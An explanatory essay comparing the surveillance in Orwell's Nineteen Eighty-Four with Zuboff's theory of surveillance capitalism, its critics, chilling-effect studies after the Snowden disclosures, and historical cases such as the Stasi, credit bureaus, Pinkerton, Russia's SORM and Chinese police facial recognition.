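# Surveillance Capitalism, the Private Surveillance Market and Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four

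## What kind of surveillance does Nineteen Eighty-Four describe?

Surveillance is the systematic watching or recording of people in order to know, influence or control them. States have long done it with police, informers and opened letters. Companies now also record what people search for, where they go and what they buy, and either use the records themselves or sell them to others, such as advertisers or governments. A smaller group of companies sells governments the tools for watching people directly. Much of the vocabulary people use to discuss surveillance in public comes from George Orwell. In his introduction to a 2009 edition of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the novelist Robert Harris noted that the Daily Mail was then reporting on town halls that used "Big Brother" laws to spy on their own employees.

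*Nineteen Eighty-Four* is set in London, in the superstate of Oceania. A single Party rules Oceania in the name of Big Brother, a leader whom nobody has ever seen but whose face is on posters on every landing. The main character, a minor official named Winston Smith, has a telescreen in his living-room wall that broadcasts Party programmes and can watch and listen at the same time. He has no say in whether it stays there. Many of today's cameras, microphones and trackers, by contrast, belong to the people they record, who chose and bought them and pay to keep them running. This is why Zuboff (2019) argues that Orwell taught his readers to expect danger only from the state.

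### The telescreen

The telescreen is an oblong metal plaque, like a dulled mirror. Winston can turn the volume down, but "there was no way of shutting it off completely". It picks up any sound above a very low whisper and transmits a picture of whatever is in front of it. It also wakes office workers with a whistle at a quarter past seven and leads them through compulsory gymnastics. Winston, whose job at the Ministry of Truth is to falsify old newspapers, uses one there to order back issues. He usually cannot tell whether anyone is watching him, but during the gymnastics the instructress shouts at "6079 Smith W." for not bending low enough.

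Winston usually cannot know whether he is being watched. How often the Thought Police, who hunt for disloyal opinions, connect to any one wire "was guesswork". He thinks they might watch everybody all the time, but he is sure only that they can tune in whenever they like. He therefore assumes that someone hears every sound he makes and, except in the dark, sees every movement.

Orwell's own figures suggest how much the surveillance relies on this uncertainty. Oceania has about 300 million inhabitants, and 85 per cent of them are proles, the working masses outside the Party. That leaves some 45 million Party members. To watch each of them round the clock in eight-hour shifts, the Thought Police would need 135 million officers. Even if one officer could follow ten screens at once, the job would take 13.5 million people, more than twice the six million members of the Inner Party, the ruling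 group. Orwell never states the size of the Thought Police, so we cannot calculate how often anyone is watched. But the system hardly depends on that, because people who cannot tell whether they are being watched must behave as though they are, and so do most of the policing themselves. Winston arranges his features into an expression of quiet optimism before he turns to face the screen. Wearing the wrong expression, such as disbelief at the news of a victory, is an offence called facecrime.

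The surveillance equipment has gaps in its coverage, and much of the plot depends on them. Winston's room happens to have an alcove where the telescreen can hear him but not see him, and he begins a diary there. He and his lover Julia arrange their first meeting in a square full of telescreens, because a dense crowd gives better cover than an empty street. The countryside has no telescreens but may have hidden microphones, so Julia picks a clearing among young ash trees too thin to conceal one.

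### Informers, police and punishment

Other people are at least as dangerous as the telescreen. Winston thinks "the amateur spy" is the greatest danger of all, and the Party trains amateurs from childhood. Its children's organisation, the Spies, hands out ear trumpets for listening at keyholes, and hardly a week passes without a newspaper paragraph about a "child hero" who has denounced their parents. Winston's neighbour Parsons, a devoted and rather stupid Party man, is arrested after his seven-year-old daughter listens at the keyhole, hears him say "Down with Big Brother" in his sleep and reports him to the patrols the next day. In the cells, he tells Winston that he is proud of her.

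The Party supplements its informers with more conventional surveillance. Officials open all letters in transit, "by a routine that was not even secret". Patrols at railway stations inspect Party members' papers, and somebody counts the evenings each member spends at the Community Centre. The Thought Police also work in disguise. Mr Charrington, an elderly junk dealer, rents Winston and Julia an upstairs room that seems to have no telescreen, but one is hidden behind a picture and Charrington is an officer of the Thought Police. Another apparent friend, O'Brien of the Inner Party, recruits the couple into an underground resistance and later interrogates Winston.

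In prison Winston comes to believe that the Thought Police have watched him for seven years, "like a beetle under a magnifying glass", and that they even put back the speck of dust he had left on the cover of his diary as a test. His captors have tortured him, which may make his belief unreliable, but they have also played him sound recordings and shown him photographs. If he is right about the seven years, the surveillance began long before he wrote anything against the Party.

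The surveillance does not serve to enforce laws, since "nothing was illegal, since there were no longer any laws". Keeping a diary would still be punished by death or twenty-five years in a labour camp. The police come at night, and usually there is no trial. Officials then strike the prisoner's name from the registers and destroy every record of what he did, so that on paper he never existed. The purges also take people "who might perhaps commit a crime at some time in the future". O'Brien tells Winston that the Party has no interest in the overt act, because "the thought is all we care about", and that it converts heretics before it kills them. O'Brien requires Winston to love Big Brother as well as obey him.

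### Who is watched

The state in Nineteen Eighty-Four leaves most of the proles, Oceania's working class, unwatched. "The great majority of proles did not even have telescreens in their homes", Orwell writes, and even the ordinary police leave them largely alone. A few agents of the Thought Police move among them, spreading false rumours and eliminating the few who seem capable of becoming dangerous. The Party has also hunted down old books as thoroughly in their districts as anywhere else. Otherwise it leaves them to beer, football and the Lottery, on the principle that "proles and animals are free".

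At the top of society, members of the Inner Party can switch their telescreens off. O'Brien does so in front of his astonished guests, and says it is unwise to leave it off for more than half an hour. Surveillance therefore falls most heavily on the Outer Party, the roughly 13 per cent of the population who staff the offices and ministries.

The reason appears in a forbidden book within the novel, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, supposedly by the Party's great enemy, Emmanuel Goldstein. Goldstein argues that the masses never revolt of their own accord, and that a ruling group has more to fear from able, ambitious people just below it and from doubt in its own ranks, so it watches the people who could replace it. A company that made its money from advertising would instead start with the 85 per cent, because most of the customers are there.

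### Technology and ownership

Goldstein's book also explains how such a state became possible. It describes past tyrannies as half-hearted and inefficient, partly because no government could keep its citizens under constant observation. Print made it easier to manipulate opinion, and film and radio took the process further. When television developed to the point where one instrument could receive and transmit at once, "private life came to an end". The police could now watch every citizen "important enough to be worth watching" twenty-four hours a day, while official propaganda played constantly and all other channels of communication were closed. Invention has since stopped in most fields but continues in war and police espionage, where one of the two great research problems is how to discover, against his will, what another person is thinking.

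Under this argument, technology is necessary for total control but not sufficient, because somebody must also own it and want to use it in this way. According to Goldstein, the Party took the factories, mines, land, houses and transport from the capitalists after the Revolution. No member owns more than petty personal belongings, but "collectively, the Party owns everything in Oceania". This means nobody can run a business making telescreens, so the Party has no contractor who could refuse an order, sell the same device abroad or keep a copy of the recordings.

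Proles may have to pay for telescreens, but that would not imply that a private company makes them. When Winston notices that the junk shop has no telescreen, Charrington replies that he never had one: "Too expensive." But Charrington is a policeman playing a part. O'Brien, who is hardly an honest witness either, says that he helped write Goldstein's book and that it is true "as description". Still, Winston finds that the book only organizes what he already knew from experience, so it is reasonable to take it as Orwell's own explanation of how Oceania works.

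Orwell had models for this state. Harris reads much of the novel as satire on Stalin's Soviet Union, with a black-moustached leader and a figure, Goldstein, who resembles the exiled Leon Trotsky. O'Brien names the German Nazis and the Russian Communists as the Party's forerunners, and faults them for lacking the courage to admit that they wanted power for its own sake. Orwell took much of the idea of three warring superstates from the American writer James Burnham, who predicted that a new class of managers would rule such blocs. The novel's rationing, rocket bombs and families sheltering in Tube stations come from wartime Britain.

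In a 1949 statement requested by an American trade union, Orwell denied that the book attacked socialism or the British Labour Party. He did not believe that the society it describes would necessarily arrive, only that "something resembling it could arrive". Harris reads the novel more broadly, as a parody of the totalitarian impulse in general, whether its source is communist, fascist or "corporate". This reading is defensible for the Party's methods but has less support in the plot, where there are no corporations left.

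### From a phone to a data broker

Describing commercial surveillance requires a few terms that Orwell did not need. Personal data is information about a person who is identifiable, either directly or by combining several records. Behavioural data is a record of what people do, such as their searches, movements, purchases, clicks and conversations. A data broker is a company that gathers personal data from many sources and sells it, usually without dealing directly with the people concerned.

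Suppose that a woman installs a free weather app and allows it to use her location. The app contains code from another firm, which pays the app's maker to include it. From time to time this code sends out the phone's position, the time, and an advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same device again. A data broker buys these records and combines them with others it has bought, perhaps from a shopping app that reports the same number. The records don't include her name, but they show that the phone is at one address at night and another during working hours. Very few people share both addresses, so anyone who looks can work out who she is. The broker, which she has never heard of, may then sell the record of her movements to a chain of gyms or to anyone else who will pay.

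The Thought Police's recordings, photographs and attendance counts are also behavioural data, but nobody in Oceania buys or sells them. Asking the same five questions about each of these very different arrangements makes them easier to compare, and the novel gives fairly definite answers for Oceania.

1. Who builds the system? The Party does, since it owns every factory and directs what remains of scientific research.
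2. Who pays? Orwell gives no accounts. Because the Party disposes of everything the country produces, the cost must fall on the population, in goods that it goes without.
3. Who is watched? The Party watches its own members, above all the Outer Party, and largely ignores the proles.
4. For what purpose? The Party wants to find and remove disloyal thought, and so to keep power, which O'Brien calls an end in itself. Profit plays no part.
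5. What limits it? No law, court, free press or competitor does. The limits are practical: the number of watchers, the range of a microphone, darkness, and the Party's indifference to most of the people it rules.

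## What is surveillance capitalism, and how does it differ from Big Brother?

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, answers nearly all of those questions differently for the present day. Companies build the system, advertisers and other businesses pay for it, and it covers almost everybody who uses a phone or the internet. Its purpose is profit, and she thinks very little limited it for about two decades. She calls this surveillance capitalism, an economic order in which firms take human experience as free raw material and sell predictions of behaviour.

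In *Big Other* (2015), Zuboff built the theory on a close reading of two articles by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. Her 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, made the phrase famous. It begins with eight definitions, the last of which describes a "coup from above". *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022) retold the history in four stages and drew a stronger political conclusion. All three works rest on a claim about how Google learned to make money, which a single search can illustrate.

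### One search at Google

Suppose a man searches Google for "knee pain after running" late one evening. He skips the first two links, reads the third for two minutes, then comes back and opens another. Besides his search terms, Google now has the time, his rough location, the links he skipped and a measure of how long he stayed away.

Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019), says that in its first years Google treated its search logs as waste and stored them carelessly. Then its engineers saw that they could use the logs to improve the search engine. If most people who type the same words settle on the third link, that link probably belongs higher up. Users supply data and get better results, and Google has nothing left over to sell. Zuboff calls this loop the behavioural value reinvestment cycle and does not object to it.

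The dot-com crash of 2000 and 2001 ended this. Google had planned to sell search licences to companies, but it had not yet found a way to make much money and its investors were threatening to leave. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their advertisements would appear beside. Google began using its logs to predict which advertisement a searcher was likely to click. The man's earlier searches for marathon dates may not improve his results tonight, but they help predict whether he will click on an advertisement for a knee brace. Zuboff calls such data behavioural surplus, meaning behavioural data beyond what a firm needs to provide or improve its service.

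The prediction, which she calls a prediction product, is a number. The first successful one was the click-through rate, the share of people who see an advertisement and click on it. To see why it is worth money, suppose the maker of the knee brace pays £1 per click. If one searcher in a hundred clicks, Google earns an average of a penny each time it shows the advertisement. If it can pick out searchers of whom three in a hundred will click, it earns three pence from the same space. Advertisers bid for these chances of a click in an automatic auction, which Zuboff calls a behavioural futures market because they are betting on what somebody will do next. In her account, the product is the prediction, the customer is the advertiser, and the man with the sore knee is the source of the raw material. She disagrees with the common saying that the user of a free service is the product.

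The boundary between improvement and surplus is less firm than this suggests. Google can use the same click both to reorder its links and to price an advertisement. Whether a record counts as surplus therefore depends on what the firm does with it, which outsiders can rarely see.

Zuboff's main evidence for the value of the surplus is Google's revenue, which rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, the year it went public. This evidence is weaker than she suggests, because some of the growth must have come from matching advertisements to search terms, which requires no profile of the user. Far more people were searching by 2004, and anyone who searches for "knee pain" is a plausible customer for a knee brace. According to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*, a review of the 2019 book, Google at first linked advertisements only to search queries, and filed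 its patent on using information about the user in 2003.

The patent application is better evidence of what the company intended. According to the passage Zuboff quotes, the system could deduce facts about users who had left their details incomplete "because of privacy considerations". Google co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data", according to the former executive Douglas Edwards. Zuboff concludes that the business needed secrecy because users who understood it might have refused. She also rejects the usual complaint that privacy is disappearing, arguing that Google kept plenty of privacy for itself and took from its users the right to decide what to reveal.

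### From predicting behaviour to shaping it

Competition drives the later steps in Zuboff's theory. Predictions improve with more data, so rival firms need to collect more of it, which she calls the extraction imperative. They then need better data from more parts of life, which she calls the prediction imperative. She uses this to explain why tracking spread from the browser into cars and kitchens. By 2018 Amazon had deals with builders to install its speakers, which contain microphones, in the ceilings of new houses. Facebook hired Google's head of online advertising, Sheryl Sandberg, in 2008, and a Facebook document from 2016 describes a system that made more than six million predictions a second.

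The surest way to predict what people will do, however, is to get them to do it. Zuboff's favourite example is Pokémon Go, a phone game that a Google spin-off released in 2016. Players walk through real streets to catch imaginary creatures. Zuboff reports that businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid the makers for each visit, and that the game steered players to those businesses. The equivalent for the man with the sore knee would be a discount that appeared on his phone as he walked past a physiotherapist. In her 2022 article, Zuboff calls this remote behavioural actuation and traces it to experiments in which Facebook tried to change users' voting and moods. Researchers dispute how much such methods achieve.

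Varian's most extreme example is a car loan. If the borrower stops making payments, he wrote, the lender can instruct the car not to start and to signal where to collect it. Varian presented this as a new form of contract, but Zuboff calls it an "un-contract". People make contracts because they cannot fully control one another, so they have to rely on promises, trust and, in the last resort, a court. A car that the lender can disable makes these unnecessary, and it leaves the borrower no chance to explain, for example, that he has been in hospital.

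Zuboff calls the ability to shape behaviour through digital devices instrumentarian power. She calls the commercial network of devices that records and shapes behaviour Big Other, in contrast with Big Brother. *All-seeing glass eye*, an extract from her 2019 book, compares Big Other to a puppet and surveillance capitalism to the puppet master. The comparison matters to her because it keeps the blame off the technology. Someone could build the same sensors and software for other purposes, and a legislature could forbid their current uses.

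In the last of her four stages, the companies become strong enough to dictate to governments. Her example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when health authorities wanted phone apps to trace infections and depended on Apple and Google, whose software runs almost every smartphone. The two companies insisted that records of who had met whom stay on people's own phones rather than in a central government database. This supports her claim that private firms can overrule elected governments, but they did so by refusing to help states collect data on their citizens.

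### Foster and McChesney's rival version

Zuboff first used the phrase in 2014. In the summer of that year, the sociologist John Bellamy Foster and the media historian Robert W. McChesney also used it, with a quite different meaning, in *Surveillance Capitalism*, an essay for the American socialist magazine Monthly Review. The magazine has stated that they coined the term (Monthly Review, 2018).

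Their account begins after the Second World War, when American industry could produce more than it could profitably sell and officials feared another Depression. Foster and McChesney argue that a vast marketing industry and permanent military spending absorbed the excess, and that finance began to do the same after the crisis of the 1970s. All three needed information about people. Marketers wanted to know whom to target and lenders wanted to know who would repay, while the military and the intelligence agencies watched for enemies abroad and at home. The "surplus" in this account is unsold economic output, not Zuboff's surplus of data.

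The state has been involved in surveillance capitalism from the start. The Defense Department paid for the internet's forerunner, ARPANET. After Congress moved to shut down Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search records on whole populations, the National Security Agency (NSA) continued it through private contractors, according to the historian Chalmers Johnson. Acxiom, then the largest American data broker, held about 1,500 data points on each of more than 200 million Americans. After September 2001 it shared data with the FBI, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. It also appointed a retired general, Wesley Clark, to its board and paid him more than $800,000 as a lobbyist.

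In Zuboff's history, the government appears mainly as the body that failed to pass laws. She describes Google and the NSA as the two leaders in analysing behaviour in real time, and in 2022 she warned that states' and companies' demands for data might merge. But she sees this merger as a danger arising from a private invention, whereas Foster and McChesney argue that companies and the state were partners before Google existed. Foster and McChesney better explain where the technology and much of the early money came from. They explain less about why a search company would want to know how long a man spends reading about his knee, and they start from a Marxist theory of chronic stagnation that most economists do not accept.

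### Is surveillance capitalism new?

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks Zuboff explains the surveillance but neglects the capitalism. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, Morozov (2019) traces this to her earlier work. Her first book, a 1988 study of computers in the workplace, uses the word "capitalism" once, in a quotation. As late as 2009 she praised Amazon, eBay and Apple for giving people what they wanted on their own terms. He reads her 2019 book as an expression of disappointment in the same companies.

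Morozov's theoretical complaint is that Zuboff explains the profits that come from behavioural surplus but not how the digital economy as a whole produces value. Without that explanation, he argues, nobody can judge her assumption that surveillance capitalism is the worst kind of capitalism available. He asks whether changing people's behaviour with data is really worse than changing it with money, as a landlord does by raising the rent. If the objection applies only to data, he suggests, Zuboff is really attacking "surveillance dataism", and a company such as Apple could satisfy her by selling privacy to people who can afford an expensive phone. Taken to its conclusion, this criticism implies that Google is an ordinary capitalist firm that found a cheap new input, as earlier firms found cheap land and labour.

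Zuboff's answer, most of which she published before Morozov wrote, is that the industrial corporation needed ordinary people as workers and customers, and this forced it over time to offer wages, careers and affordable goods. Her example is Henry Ford's five-dollar day. Google, she argues, does not need its users as workers or customers, because its workforce is small and its customers are advertisers. In 1990 the three largest Detroit carmakers had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014 the three largest Silicon Valley companies had almost the same revenue, $247 billion, but 137,000 employees.

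These figures show a real difference, but a narrower one than Zuboff draws from them. Google's users get a search engine in return. Advertisers will pay to reach the man with the sore knee only if he can afford a brace, so Google still depends indirectly on other people's wages. Zuboff also concedes part of Morozov's case when she borrows from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued that capitalism had turned human life into labour, nature into land and exchange into money, so that people could buy and sell all three. She adds behaviour as a fourth. On that view, turning things into commodities is an old process, and only its extension to behaviour is new.

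Morozov's criticism of Zuboff's remedies is out of date. He found little in the book beyond new rights and laws, and he suspected that her programme would end up serving Apple. In the 2022 article, Zuboff lists Apple among the surveillance capitalist giants and argues that regulation will not be enough and that democracies should abolish the secret mass extraction of data. But she doesn't take up his preferred alternative, some form of common ownership of data.

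Marxist writers have responded to Zuboff in two ways. In New Left Review, Lucas's *The Surveillance Business* returns to a 2002 book by Zuboff and James Maxmin, in which consumers have desires before any business comes along, and great entrepreneurs such as Josiah Wedgwood and Henry Ford succeed by discovering and serving them. A theory that starts with consumers will tend to treat surveillance as a betrayal of customers and cover workers less. *Surveillance Capitalism: a Marx-inspired account* accepts Zuboff's description and argues that users' relation to surveillance capitalists is much like that of workers to factory owners, including the alienation that Marx described. Zuboff rejects the parallel because Google takes records of what users do, not their labour. If the parallel is sound, the Marxist remedies of organisation and ownership apply; otherwise, Zuboff has a stronger case for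 new concepts.

### Big Brother and Big Other

The Party and the companies Zuboff describes both collect as much data as they can, but the Party does so to control what its members think. Zuboff writes that instrumentarian power "does not care what we think, feel or do", provided that people do it where the devices can record it. She calls this attitude formal indifference. A man who hates Google and searches for ways to damage it still supplies data and sees advertisements. Zuboff concludes that instrumentarian power is trying to automate people, whereas totalitarian power tried to break them.

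The two also differ in how much they reveal. Oceania makes no secret of the telescreen, so Party members police themselves, which Zuboff calls anticipatory conformity. In her earlier work she explained it through the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could see into every cell without the prisoners knowing where he was looking. A company that sells predictions, by contrast, does better if people forget they are being recorded. If the man decides not to search for his symptoms in case somebody is keeping a record, the company loses that data.

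Zuboff therefore expects self-censorship to fade as Big Other spreads and to be replaced by what she calls automaticity, in which people respond to cues without noticing that they are conforming. She also thinks people will be unable to escape Big Other. One could walk out of a panopticon, and Winston could find an alcove or a clearing, but she expects connected devices to be everywhere. She wrote this in 2015 as a forecast of "a near future", and people can still leave their phones at home.

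Zuboff's strongest example of power without terror comes from politics. In the 2016 US presidential election, Donald Trump's campaign used Facebook's targeting tools to discourage some Black citizens from voting. The British broadcaster Channel 4 News found that in one Milwaukee precinct, where 80 per cent of potential voters were Black, the campaign had marked nearly half of them for "deterrence", and that turnout fell from 75 per cent in 2012 to 56 per cent in 2016. Nobody was threatened, and Zuboff writes that this was "not the totalitarian nightmare of Big Brother". The wider declines she cites were smaller, with Black turnout falling by 5.3 percentage points in the swing states, where the campaign concentrated its targeting, and by 4.3 points elsewhere. The one-point difference leaves most of the decline to other causes, including Barack Obama's absence from the ballot.

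The example also shows the limit of formal indifference. Facebook may not have cared who voted, but its customer cared a great deal. When a company rents out the means of influencing people, those people are subject to the customer's aims, which may be as political as the Party's.

Zuboff's claim that readers of Orwell expected danger only from the state is too sweeping. In 1974 the US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas wrote that Americans lived in "an Orwellian age". His list of those compiling dossiers began with commercial credit bureaus, ahead of the police and the CIA. The following year a law journal published "Little Brother Is Watching You", an article on consumer reports. By the 1990s "Little Brothers" was a common name for companies with databases. The question was whether Orwell's picture helped people to understand these companies.

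### Kafka's court and Huxley's pleasures

The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy and Power* (2001) that Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* describes databases better than *Nineteen Eighty-Four* does. In the novel, officials arrest Josef K., a bank employee, without telling him the charge. He spends a year trying to learn what the court has on him, but he never sees his file, and two men finally take him away and kill him. Nobody in the court seems to hate him or even to be very interested in him.

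Solove argues that the way people picture a problem affects the laws they write. Those who think of Big Brother look for someone spying on hidden things, and for the fear and embarrassment that follow. This works well for wiretaps, and a federal appeals court said that Congress passed the 1968 wiretapping law partly to "guard against the realization of Orwellian fears". But most people don't hide their address or their grocery shopping, and often no human looks at the record, so a lawmaker who is looking for spies may conclude that such data does no harm. In 1994 a US congressman called erroneous credit reports an "Orwellian nightmare", although the Thought Police's file on Winston is, as far as the reader can tell, accurate. Someone whom a bank turns down because of a mistake in a file they have never seen is in the position of Kafka's Josef K.

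The Orwellian picture can also make people distrust a government privacy regulator, because they see the state as the danger. Solove quotes the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who in 1996 expected Americans to see a government data protection board as "calling on 'Big Brother' to protect citizens from 'Big Brother'".

A lawmaker thinking of Kafka would ask whether people can see their files, correct them and take some part in decisions based on them. If an insurer bought a score that draws on the runner's searches and raised his premium, the lawmaker would ask whether the runner could find out why and challenge it. These questions are useful, and Solove's indifferent bureaucracy anticipates Zuboff's formal indifference by more than a decade. But the Kafka picture also has limits. Because it directs attention to errors and confusion, it is little help in understanding a system that predicts people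 correctly, gives them what they seem to want and never confronts them with a decision. It also doesn't cover a government that knows exactly which dissident it is looking for.

Aldous Huxley had imagined the smooth system in *Brave New World* (1932). His World State breeds people for their jobs, trains them in their sleep to enjoy their place and gives them a pleasant drug called soma. It has little need to watch them, because few want anything forbidden. In October 1949 Huxley, who had once taught Orwell at Eton, wrote to him about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He doubted that rulers could keep a boot on people's faces indefinitely, and expected them to find that making people love their servitude took less effort and wasted less.

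Huxley's supporters can point to services that people enjoy and would hate to lose, but the users of these services are less content than Huxley's citizens. When Facebook failed for a few hours in some American cities in 2014, many users rang 911, the emergency number. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, however, 91 per cent of American adults agreed that consumers had lost control of their personal data, and only 55 per cent were willing to share some information in return for free services. Zuboff describes the mood as numbness and resigned cynicism, and compares the choice to a pact with the devil that nobody should have to make. Orwell did not overlook pleasure either, since the Party uses it to keep the proles quiet.

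The case for Orwell's relevance became much stronger in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency collected telephone records and internet data on an enormous scale. Some of the data came from the largest internet companies under a programme called PRISM. In a television message that Christmas, Snowden said that the microphones and cameras in Orwell's novel were nothing compared with what was now available. A federal judge, Richard Leon, had just called the NSA's collection of phone records "almost Orwellian". The disclosures showed that data collected by private companies could also end up in the hands of the state.

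Unlike the telescreen, though, the NSA's surveillance had until then been unknown to the public, so people could not adjust their behaviour to it. The disclosures put ordinary internet users in roughly Winston's position, aware that they might be watched.

### Do people censor themselves when they know?

Wikipedia gave researchers a way to find out, because its parent foundation publishes view counts for each article. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared monthly traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013. The articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Jonathon Penney reasoned that reading an encyclopaedia is legal and harmless, so a sudden fall in readers after the news broke would suggest that people were avoiding topics that might look suspicious.

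Traffic to the articles dropped by nearly 30 per cent, according to Citizen Lab (2016), the University of Toronto research group where Penney was a fellow. It fell further for topics that people in a separate survey had rated as especially sensitive. The second result is more persuasive because a general loss of interest in terrorism would reduce traffic to all 48 articles, but would not obviously reduce it most where readers had most reason to worry about their privacy.

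The study's page counts show how many people stayed away, but not why. The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 had probably sent many readers to some of these articles shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look steeper. But separate work by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, which Zuboff cites in her 2015 paper, also found that after June 2013 people made fewer Google searches for terms that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. The effect that Orwell described, anticipatory conformity, needs neither torture nor a telescreen. It persisted, at least towards the state, in a country where Wikipedia readers had little reason to expect arrest.

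Evidence on how people react to commercial tracking is harder to interpret. Zuboff cites a 2014 Financial Times survey in which Europeans and Americans reported substantially changing their online behaviour to protect their privacy, but such reports are weaker evidence than counts of what people read. She also cites a study of young Americans by Chris Hoofnagle and colleagues (2010), which attributed their apparent carelessness online mainly to a lack of knowledge about how companies could use their data. If that is right, a small reaction to commercial tracking may only mean that people have not yet learned much about it. News of the NSA programmes broke within a few days in June 2013, so Penney could compare the months before and after. Most people have learned about advertising trackers gradually, from cookie notices and ads that follow them around the web, so there is no similar date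 around which to measure a change.

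## Who has built the world's surveillance systems: governments or companies?

In Orwell's novel the Party carries out all the surveillance, and in Zuboff's account of Google a company does. Most real surveillance systems involve both governments and companies. People who compare these systems sometimes claim that private firms build them as often as governments do, but this is hard to test because "build" can mean at least five jobs: designing a system, paying for it, owning it, operating it, and ordering its use against particular people. When a city puts cameras in its main square, a manufacturer designs them and taxpayers pay for them. The city may own or lease them, a security contractor may watch the screens, and a police inspector may decide whose face to look for. It is therefore only partly right to say that either the manufacturer or the city built the system.

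The table shows how these jobs were usually divided in five historical cases, with the telescreen for comparison. The Stasi was East Germany's secret police, and the Retail Credit Company is the American firm now called Equifax. Pinkerton was an American detective agency, and SORM is the system Russia's security service, the FSB, uses to monitor telephone and internet traffic.

| System | Who designs it | Who pays | Who owns it | Who operates it | Who orders its use |
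|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescreens in Oceania | The Party | The population, through the Party | The Party | Thought Police | The Party |
| Stasi | The state | The state | The state | Officers and informers | The state |
| Retail Credit Company | The company | Shops and insurers | The company | Company inspectors | Shops and insurers |
| Pinkerton's spying on unions | The agency | Employers | The agency | Undercover agents | Employers |
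| SORM | The state sets the specification, firms make the equipment | Telephone and internet companies | Telephone and internet companies | The FSB | The FSB |
| Chinese police facial recognition | Companies | Mostly local governments | Mostly local governments | Police | Police |

### The Stasi

The Stasi came closest to doing all five jobs itself. In the autumn of 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 of East Germany's some 16.4 million people. It also had roughly 189,000 informers, who reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their own families. Including them, the ratio was about one in 60. If Oceania had as many full-time officers per head as East Germany, the Thought Police would number about 1.7 million, far too few to watch every Party member around the clock. The East German ratio also overstates the number of watchers, because the Stasi's staff included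 a guards regiment of about 11,000 soldiers, as well as drivers and passport officers.

Stasi officers steamed open letters and tapped telephones, and a technical division developed bugs and hidden cameras. The state owned the post office, the telephone network and nearly all the factories, so the Stasi seldom needed private firms, although it did smuggle in Western computers that East German industry could not match. The Stasi was limited more by its reliance on paper files, which filled about 111 kilometres of shelving by the end and were useful only once somebody had found and read them. Since 1992 people have been able to apply to read their own files.

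### Credit bureaus and detectives

Private firms kept files on strangers more than a century before the Stasi existed. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant whose business had nearly collapsed in the financial panic of 1837, opened the Mercantile Agency. He recruited correspondents, many of them country lawyers, to report whether the shopkeepers in their towns paid their debts, whether they drank and what their neighbours thought of them. Abraham Lincoln was one of these correspondents. Wholesalers deciding whether to give a shopkeeper credit could subscribe and have a clerk at the office read the entry aloud to them. The agency later became part of Dun & Bradstreet, which still sells reports on businesses.

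The Retail Credit Company did something similar for ordinary households. Two brothers, Cator and Guy Woolford, founded it in Atlanta in 1899 and sold local grocers a book that listed which customers paid promptly, which paid slowly and which should pay cash. Life insurers proved to be better clients, and for them the company's inspectors visited applicants' neighbours to ask about the applicants' drinking, housekeeping and love affairs. By the 1960s the company had files on tens of millions of Americans, many of whom did not know it. Congress responded in 1970 with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gave people the right to learn and dispute what their files contained. These rights fit Solove's Kafkaesque reading of databases. The company became Equifax in 1975. Government had little part in designing, paying for or running the business, though American credit bureaus let the FBI consult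 their files.

Detective agencies sold surveillance to employers. In the 1870s the president of the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad, which also owned coal mines, hired Pinkerton to investigate the Molly Maguires, a secret society of Irish miners whom he blamed for murders in the Pennsylvania coalfields. A Pinkerton agent, James McParland, lived among the miners under a false name for more than two years. His testimony helped convict many of the twenty men Pennsylvania hanged. The railroad's president, a lawyer, prosecuted some of the cases himself. A private company ordered and paid for the surveillance, while the state ran the trials and executions. In 1893 Congress barred the federal government from employing Pinkerton agents, but private employers could still hire them. A Senate committee in the 1930s found that General Motors had paid detective agencies nearly $1 million in about two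 and a half years, largely to spy on unions.

Companies were building surveillance systems for their own customers long before the internet. The miners had at least as much to fear from a Pinkerton agent as from a policeman, which weakens the idea that private surveillance is milder than government surveillance.

### Russia makes the telephone companies pay

Under SORM, which dates from the 1990s, the Russian state writes the technical requirements, and telephone and internet companies must buy approved equipment, connect it to their networks and run a line to the local FSB office, all at their own expense. An FSB officer can then choose a number and listen from a terminal without the company learning which number it is. Later rules extended the system to internet traffic, and a 2016 law requires operators to store the content of messages for up to six months.

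Russian law requires a court order for an interception, but the officer need not show it to the company. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that this direct access made the system especially prone to abuse and that Russia's rules violated the right to private life. A 1994 American law also requires telephone companies to make their networks easy to tap, but the company receives the order and its own employee must switch on the tap. That employee can notice that an order is missing, or refuse. In Russia, a private company can own and pay for all the equipment and still have no say in its use.

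### Who supplies China's police?

In China, the state mostly buys its surveillance systems from companies. Some of these are private, such as the facial-recognition firms Yitu and Megvii, but Hikvision, one of the world's largest makers of security cameras, is controlled by a state-owned electronics group. In August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The police decided what the system was for, and a company built it.

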